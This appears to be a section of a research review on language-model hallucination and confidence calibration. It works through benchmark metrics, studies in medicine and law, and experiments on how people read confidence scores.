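A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model has more than an even chance of being right. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it can be 50% even if only 5% of the model's answers are false.

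Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right. The table compares this with two ways of declining half of them.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | −20 | 60% |
| Declines every second question | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | −10 | 60% |
| Declines the 50 it is least sure of | 35 | 15 | 50 | 23% | +20 | 30% |

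A model that declines every second question, whether or not it knows the answer, cuts its hallucination rate by more than half, although its remaining answers are as unreliable as before. Something like this seems to happen in practice. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines almost every question. The index is harder to improve by declining questions, but a program that declined all of them would still have scored 0 in the 2025 results and come fourth among 36 models.

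The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. A model that answers 50 questions correctly, answers 12 incorrectly and declines 38 has a rate of 24%. If it then learns the answers to 29 of the questions it declined, it still gives 12 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 57%.

### The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Claude Fable 5.2 also has a rate of about 57%. Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The figures for Claude and Gemini below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rate for GPT comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones, and the limits are inferred from the models' places in the rankings.

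| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | at most 77% | at least 13% | 59% | at most 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most 65% | under 4% | 4% | at most 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 50% | under 4% | 4% | at most 48 |

The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Because of rounding, the real rate for Fable 5.2 could be from about 51% to 63%, so the table doesn't show whether it guesses less than the GPT models.

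The upper limit on Argon's share of correct answers comes from the October launch of the current question set, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with an index of 48 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, so it would have taken the lead if it had answered more than about half of the questions correctly. It must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, close to half of them.

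Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. For a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, the matching penalty is 9 points per error. With 79 correct answers and 12 errors per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a model that declines every question. Argon would score above zero if it answered at least 27% of the questions correctly. The official index puts Fable 5.2 well ahead because it deducts only 1 point per error.

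These rates don't carry over to everyday questions. The set is deliberately difficult, and the October revision removed questions that most models could already answer. It also corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions, but any that remain account for a larger share of measured errors as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, a quarter of its 12 errors per 100 questions would be mistakes in the answer key. Contamination seems to be a smaller problem. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

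The prompt may matter more than any of this, since ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot that declining is better than answering wrongly. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, so it declined about 1%. By the definition above, its hallucination rate was about 97%. That test used an older Gemini model and different questions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference from Gemini 4 is due to the prompt.

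Current results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, show little about how reliable models' confidence is. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, and ranks models by accuracy. On HLE-Diamond's knowledge questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 58% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 50%. A well-calibrated model's average confidence on these questions would match its accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show whether a model's confidence does. Artificial Analysis' separate index for decision-making models now includes a multiple-choice version that lets models decline to answer. The developers' technical reports that Hu and colleagues reviewed gave no calibration figures.

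### Confidence in answers found in documents

Many companies use models to find facts in their own files, where recall is less important. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one leading model from each of six companies on 41 invented finance and insurance questions. To answer each question, the model had to combine several facts from a folder of documents. The folder held only the relevant documents in the "clean" condition and also held many irrelevant ones in the "buried" condition. Each model answered every question three times in each condition and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

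Sánchez concludes that models routinely state 90% to 100% confidence and are right far less often. The two models for which he gives details in the main text differ a great deal, however. These are the answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more:

| Model | Folder | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Clean | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Buried | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
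| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by 16 or 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in this range with the clean folder and slightly overconfident with the buried one. It was less reliable at a confidence of 80 to 89, where only about 65% of its answers were right in each condition.

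The grouped figures for the buried folder also give a rough estimate of how well each model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. If answers in the same confidence group count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Whether GPT-5.6-sol stopped searching on its own was a better indicator of a correct answer than its stated confidence. In about a fifth of its attempts with the buried folder, the model used up its search budget and then had to answer. It was right in 44% of these cases, compared with 88% when it stopped on its own. This indicator has an AUROC of about 0.71. A company could record it without asking the model anything, though it applies only to tasks that involve a search.

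Across all six models with the buried folder, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. That share depends heavily on the grading, because the grading program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong when its date or amount was written differently from the reference. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. Confident errors were common under every grading Sánchez tried, but their exact frequency is uncertain. There were also only 41 questions, two of them defective, and repeating a question three times adds much less information than asking three different ones.

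A single confidence score is even harder to interpret when a reply contains many claims. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model gave him accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. He detected the errors by questioning inconsistencies in its account, and then checked the source documents. He therefore recommends linking every claim to a passage that someone else can check. This is one incident, so it can't show how often models mix accurate and false claims in this way.

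### The same question on different days

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the first results of a project in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

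Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. In a few cases a chatbot clearly failed to give a consistent answer, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. These cases show that products people use can fail this way, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often they do.

An agreement score computed from ten samples drawn within a minute doesn't measure whether the answer will be the same days or weeks later. In the meantime, the company may update the model, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages. The score can therefore be close to 1 for an answer that changes the next day.

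Consistent answers can also be wrong. Full Fact found chatbots that presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. If a chatbot keeps giving the old benefit rate after the rate changes, its answers agree perfectly but are wrong. Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Such an answer could be right for a user in England and wrong for one in Scotland, so no single confidence score would suit both.

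### Small open models near the top of the scale

Stated confidence is much less informative in small open models than in the best commercial ones. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families on 524 trivia questions. Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that the models would state at least 95% confidence in more than 60% of their answers. They did so in 91.7% of answers on average, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Two never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

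The AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.683, and a short calculation shows why it could hardly be high. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives the same top score to 97% of its answers. Even if the other 3% were all wrong, they would be only a tenth of its errors. The remaining errors would tie with the right answers, so the AUROC could be at most

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

Cacioli also tried a prompt that asked for confidence in one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt told the model to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation but didn't ask for an answer first, so most models may have named a category without answering the question. The result therefore probably shows little about whether stated confidence is more reliable in words than in numbers.

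The confidence numbers the models wrote contained a little information. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence was higher on easier questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 also stated lower confidence when it had reasoned for longer. These results come from one short prompt and fixed greedy answers, and a prompt that asks for several candidate answers might do better. Model size doesn't fully explain the saturation either. According to Cacioli, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* found the same saturation on both trivia and SimpleQA, while other work found more graded confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

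### Size, reasoning effort and newer releases

Larger models usually give better confidence estimates than smaller ones from the same family, but part of the apparent gain comes from higher accuracy. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score in every comparison within a generation, but that score also improves when a model gets more questions right. The contrast between Cacioli's small models and Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence for an effect of size. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. But the tests used different questions and prompts.

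How often a model abstains isn't closely related to its size or general ability. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of the questions correctly, and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, which answered 39% correctly.

There is little sign that more reasoning effort improves calibration. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. With 200 questions, the standard error of each score can be as much as 0.02, although using the same questions at each setting makes the comparison somewhat more precise. On AA-Omniscience, going from high to maximum effort raised Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy from 77% to 79%, but its hallucination rate stayed at about 57%. More effort may even lead to more guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the two lowest hallucination rates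 at medium effort but was not among the three lowest at high effort, so its rate there is probably at least 8%.

Newer releases are more reliable factually. The highest score on the AA-Omniscience index was 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude Opus 4.1, and 67 a year later. Among the questions that the leading model answered, the share it got wrong fell from about 46% to 13%. The questions changed in between, but the newer set is slightly harder for most models.

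Most of the gain in Anthropic's models came from knowing more. Opus 4.1 gave a false answer to about 49% of the questions it didn't get right, and Fable 5.2 did so for about 57%, so there is no sign that Fable 5.2 has become more willing to decline. It doesn't necessarily judge its own knowledge less well, because the questions it still fails may be the most misleading ones. For OpenAI's models, the share of missed questions answered falsely fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

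Google's models changed the most. Earlier in 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17%, for a Grok model, and two Gemini 4 models have since reached 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to fewer hallucinations. But fewer false answers don't show that a model can give an accurate number for its confidence, and the tests of stated confidence don't cover the newest models. The most recent models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and those in Sánchez's audit are Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

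A measurement can also become outdated within weeks. Artificial Analysis published its first results for Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. By 19 November, Google had replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). A user who had set a confidence threshold for Argon's answers would have to check a new batch of answers from Neon.

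## Studies in medicine, in law and with people who see the scores

Suppose a clinic asks a model 10,000 factual questions, and 9,000 of the answers are right. A confidence score flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones for checking. People must then check 2,600 answers, of which 800 are wrong. If they correct all 800, 200 wrong answers remain among the 7,400 that nobody checks, or 2.7%.

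This would be a good score compared with those tested so far. Its AUROC is about 0.88 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To get the remaining error rate below 1% with the same number of false alarms, it would have to flag about 93% of the errors.

The score may also catch fewer errors on new questions. The table keeps the false alarms at 20% of the right answers.

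| Share of errors caught | Answers to check | Errors left | Error rate among unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,600 | 200 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 2,400 | 400 | 5.3% |
| 40% | 2,200 | 600 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10.0% |

In the last row, using the score is no better than picking answers at random. The clinic might not notice the decline, because its staff would have fewer answers to check and find fewer errors.

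Harder questions raise the error rate among unchecked answers even if the score works as well as before. If the model gets only 7,000 of 10,000 answers right and the score still catches 80% of the errors, 600 errors remain among 6,200 unchecked answers, or 9.7%.

A service that withholds flagged answers instead of checking them also loses the correct answers that were flagged. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUROC values and puts this loss at about 28% even for an AUROC of 0.85, which it treats as the upper limit.

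### Medical exam questions

Most tests of confidence scores in medicine use exam questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) gave 1,810 such questions to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Of the questions, 870 cover six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics. The other 940 come from practice tests in five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and speech-language pathology. Each question has four options, and the models write out an answer that names one.

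The researchers compared token probabilities, confidence stated in a second step, and semantic entropy from ten samples. Semantic entropy did best overall. In a run at a temperature of 1, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, depending on the model, and its ECE from 0.03 to 0.12. The questions' answer options help semantic entropy because a program can group the samples by the option they name, which it can't do for a doctor's open question.

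As in the general comparisons, the same AUROC is more useful when the model is more accurate. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B both had an AUROC of 0.87, but the 3B model answered 42% of the questions correctly and the 70B model 78%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a user who tolerates errors in 5% of accepted answers could accept about 9% of the 3B model's answers and about 56% of the 70B model's.

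Testoni and Calixto also computed semantic entropy for three OpenAI models. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with the number of wrong answers calculated from its accuracy:

| Field | Share right | Wrong answers, about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 6 | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Occupational therapy | 89% | 20 | 0.88 |
| Pediatrics | 90% | 15 | 0.84 |
| Biomedical engineering | 89% | 16 | 0.81 |
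| Infectious diseases | 89% | 16 | 0.76 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 14 | 0.75 |
| Neurology | 88% | 18 | 0.75 |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 90% | 15 | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 25 | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 89 | 0.50 |

Testoni and Calixto conclude that reliability depends on the specialty, but many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. With about 15 wrong answers in a specialty, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.05 to 0.08.

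Faulty questions may explain the result for speech-language pathology, which is too low to be a statistical accident. All 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1, got between 27% and 35% of the questions right, and guessing would give 25%. It would be odd if a model that gets 94% right in clinical psychology knew almost nothing about a related field, and if model size made so little difference. An answer key with many mistakes would produce this pattern, including the AUROC of 0.50.

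The paper also reports very low calibration errors for the OpenAI models, but at least one of them can't be right. For GPT-4.1 on speech-language pathology, it reports an average of 0.016 for the ECE and the Brier score. A model that is right 31% of the time, with scores that don't separate right from wrong answers, has a Brier score of at least about 0.21, so the average should be above 0.1.

The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers less well on harder types of question, and questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest.

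Testoni and Calixto tried an estimator that needs only one run on two models that reason before answering. It counts the words and word fragments, the questions, and the occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. They fitted a regression to these counts on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. On the common specialties, it came close to semantic entropy, which needs ten runs. On the less common ones, it still worked for a DeepSeek model but helped little for the other model, s1.1-32B. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both models, as longer answers were in the general tests of answer length.

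The researchers also used conformal prediction to build sets of options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sets contained it 85.5% of the time, and coverage was below 90% in all six common specialties.

### Stated confidence on exam questions

The most recent commercial models in these medical tests are from 2025. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six of them 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. After answering, each model received its answer back and rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

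| Model | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the questions, and 100 questions is a small number for measuring an ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that was right about 90% of the time, with scores spread evenly over three bins, would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone. Chance may therefore explain almost all of the ECE for skin, but it does not explain all of the ECE for social and preventive medicine.

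Even the low figures at the top of the table don't show that the scores are useful. GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so if it had stated 91% confidence in every answer, its average ECE would have been about 0.03, half the actual figure. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Boie and colleagues report no measure of discrimination, so their main results don't show how well either model's stated confidence would help a doctor spot wrong answers.

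*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, did compare confidence in right and wrong answers. It used 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties, plus two rewordings of each. Twelve models divided 100% of confidence among the four options. All except GPT-4o were older than the models just described. GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Assuming bell curves with the spread the paper reports, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60. No other model's gap was much larger, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

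General overconfidence was not GPT-4o's problem here, since its average confidence was 63% and its accuracy 74%.

### Missing information and material closer to practice

A medical exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and one of the options is right, but in practice a patient's record may lack a test result, or none of the obvious diagnoses may fit. Several teams have changed exam questions to imitate these situations.

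*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on MedMCQA questions altered to make the clinical information ambiguous or incomplete. The models' accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but their confidence did not properly track the decline. When the right answer was not among the options, some models kept giving wrong answers with high confidence, while others were better at abstaining.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, also used medical multiple-choice questions. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. The option is easy to add, but a doctor who types an ordinary question into a chatbot doesn't include one. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also cites work by Cocchieri and colleagues in which models often chose an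 answer even though they could have abstained.

Agreement among samples has a similar weakness on unusual problems, because sampling can't detect an error that a model repeats. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports tests on clinical problems where models tend to follow a familiar pattern that doesn't apply. OpenAI's o1 and models from Google and DeepSeek had low accuracy, but their samples agreed so often that agreement greatly overstated their chance of being right. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

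Some studies use real clinical material, but they test tasks other than answering factual questions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* mentions work by Swaminathan and colleagues, who reduced the impact of a system's errors in extracting facts from clinical text by letting it abstain from uncertain decisions. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's average confidence was 56% when it was right about a fracture and 65% when it was wrong. Both models are old, and reading an image is a different skill from recalling a fact, so these figures are weak evidence of how newer models would do on a question about a drug.

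None of these studies followed doctors who used a confidence score while treating patients. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of research on medical models, found that only a minority of studies measured calibration.

### Questions about legal authority

False answers are a well-documented problem for lawyers, but most of the evidence consists of error counts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The paper also cites a test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures don't include how confident the systems were, so they can't be used to test confidence scores.

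*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on questions about real American federal cases, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion, and whether the court affirmed the decision below. The study drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and compared the confidence score for each answer with whether the answer matched the official record. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident.

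GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Calibration was also worse for lower courts and more complex questions, partly because the models favored famous names. For example, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often when asked who wrote an opinion. People without a lawyer are the least able to notice a mistake, and they would also get the least reliable scores because their cases are often in lower courts. All four models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

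Demir's own experiment tests current models on a harder task, in which the right holding (a statement of what a court decided) may be missing. It uses the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a larger collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings the citing court attributed to that case. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer is a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies.

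Six ordinary language models from five companies still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o mini) of the items where none of the holdings offered was right. In a small additional test, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 0.91 on the holdings it chose wrongly, and its expected calibration error was 0.29.

Demir compared these models with four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The first of them, Jev, came out in September 2026. The probability the decision models gave to "none" separated items with a correct holding from items without one, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89.

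| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Said "none" when one was right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30% | 26% | 0.78 |
| d1-ultra | 41% | 10% | 0.86 |
| pplx-decider | 57% | 2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 61% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | – |

pplx-decider has the better score, although Jev looks safest in the first column. By default, pplx-decider rarely answers "none", but a user with access to its probabilities can lower the threshold and catch many more of the missing authorities. However, a good score is not always an advantage over a good model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave no probabilities, recognized 62% of the items without a right holding, compared with 58% for pplx-decider at the same rate of false alarms.

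The two kinds of model worked better together. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option. On the items held back for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was present but a person had to look anyway, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The total number of reviews must be higher, because this figure excludes items where the right holding was missing.

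A lawyer would care most about how many of the citations the system gives are wrong, but both percentages are shares of all items, including those where it gave no citation. Demir's figures imply that about 24% of the citations Gemini gave on its own were wrong, as were between 14% and 17% of those that both models agreed on. However, Demir deliberately removed the right holding from almost a third of the items, and the true share in legal practice is unknown.

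When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, wrong citations fell sharply, to about 2% or less of all items. But for most pairs of models, the best policy then sent more than half of the items to a person.

Law firms often can't send client material to an outside service, so Demir also trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to run on a firm's own computer. Before training, the model had an ECE of 0.504 and an AUROC of 0.66. After training on 10,000 labelled items, it had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.89, but it still chose a holding in 38% of the items where none was right. A version trained only on Jev's probabilities, without labels, had almost the same ECE but an AUROC of only 0.78, about the same as Jev's.

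This is still a test with fixed options, and its items came from the same collection as the training items. Authority can also be missing for other reasons, such as a later court overruling the case. Another legal study, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), applies a threshold with a controlled error rate to 1,000 cases, but its task is to predict court decisions rather than answer factual questions.

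### What people think a confidence score means

How much a score helps depends on how many of the flagged answers people check. In the example of the 10,000 answers, people checked every flagged answer, and 200 errors were left. If they check only half of the flagged answers, chosen at random, 600 errors are left, and 6.9% of the unchecked answers are wrong.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how users respond to such information. They first interviewed eight Americans between 16 and 29 who used chatbots regularly. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the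 answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

These misunderstandings matter even if the score is perfectly calibrated. About one in seven answers scored "85%" will then be wrong, but someone who reads the score as a sign that the system has checked the answer expects no errors.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) or legal matters (77%), compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

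Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, simple physics, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, icons for sources, or sources together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

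Participants who saw some sign of confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence shown and the answer's correctness thus had similarly small effects on the ratings. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high, but readers without medical training were unlikely to notice.

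The researchers deliberately paired confidence levels with answers so that the levels were unrelated to whether the answers were right. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a confidence indicator, but not whether a reliable one would help them find errors.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect. This is expected, since someone who knows whether an answer is right no longer needs a score. Outside an experiment, users often have to act before they find out, so their initial trust may be the only trust that affects their decision.

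Trust fell more after a display of high confidence than after one of low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging, and suggest that cautious scores may be better for users. The larger drop may be partly due to trust starting higher.

People trusted the medical answers less than the others, with or without a confidence indicator. According to the paper's discussion, the indicators also had weaker effects on medical questions. The statistical tests give little support for this, because the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

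Participants also only looked at a picture; they couldn't open a source and didn't have to make a decision. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson that did examine reliance. It found that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. An indicator can therefore make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

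Preference is not a good substitute for such a test. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was, in two experiments with 208 participants. People preferred and trusted a design that colored every phrase by its score, and they found its answers easier to check than plain text. Greater trust is an improvement only if the scores are accurate.

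### What models know and what users believe

A model may have useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations. With the models' usual explanations, people's confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

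The researchers then varied how much uncertainty the explanations expressed and selected those whose wording matched the model's confidence. Both gaps shrank for all three models they tested, although people's calibration was generally still worse than the models'. They applied this selection to judgments people had already made, so the result shows what matching the language could achieve rather than how a working chatbot would perform.

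Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the matched wording makes that answer more convincing.

### Scores in deployed systems and the rules for using them

No published study appears to have compared the confidence scores of a medical or legal system in everyday use with whether its answers were right. Among proposals to use such scores, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinics, but its evidence comes from general question answering and long texts, not from patients.

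To judge how well such a gate works, a hospital would have to check a random sample of the unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones. In the example of the 10,000 answers, staff who check only flagged answers find 800 errors among 2,600 if the score works well. If it catches only 40% of the errors, they find 400 among 2,200. They could easily conclude that the model had improved, while the number of errors they didn't see had tripled from 200 to 600.

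The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Boie and colleagues note. This requirement doesn't by itself set an error rate that confidence scores must meet, or the number of unflagged answers that someone should check.

American courts make the person who files a document responsible for verifying its citations. Demir describes a California rule that requires courts to adopt generative AI policies addressing hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not made up. Appeals courts already punish unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar.

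Courts also require lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, wherever it came from. A lawyer can use confidence scores to decide which authorities to read first, but must still read those that score 0.99.
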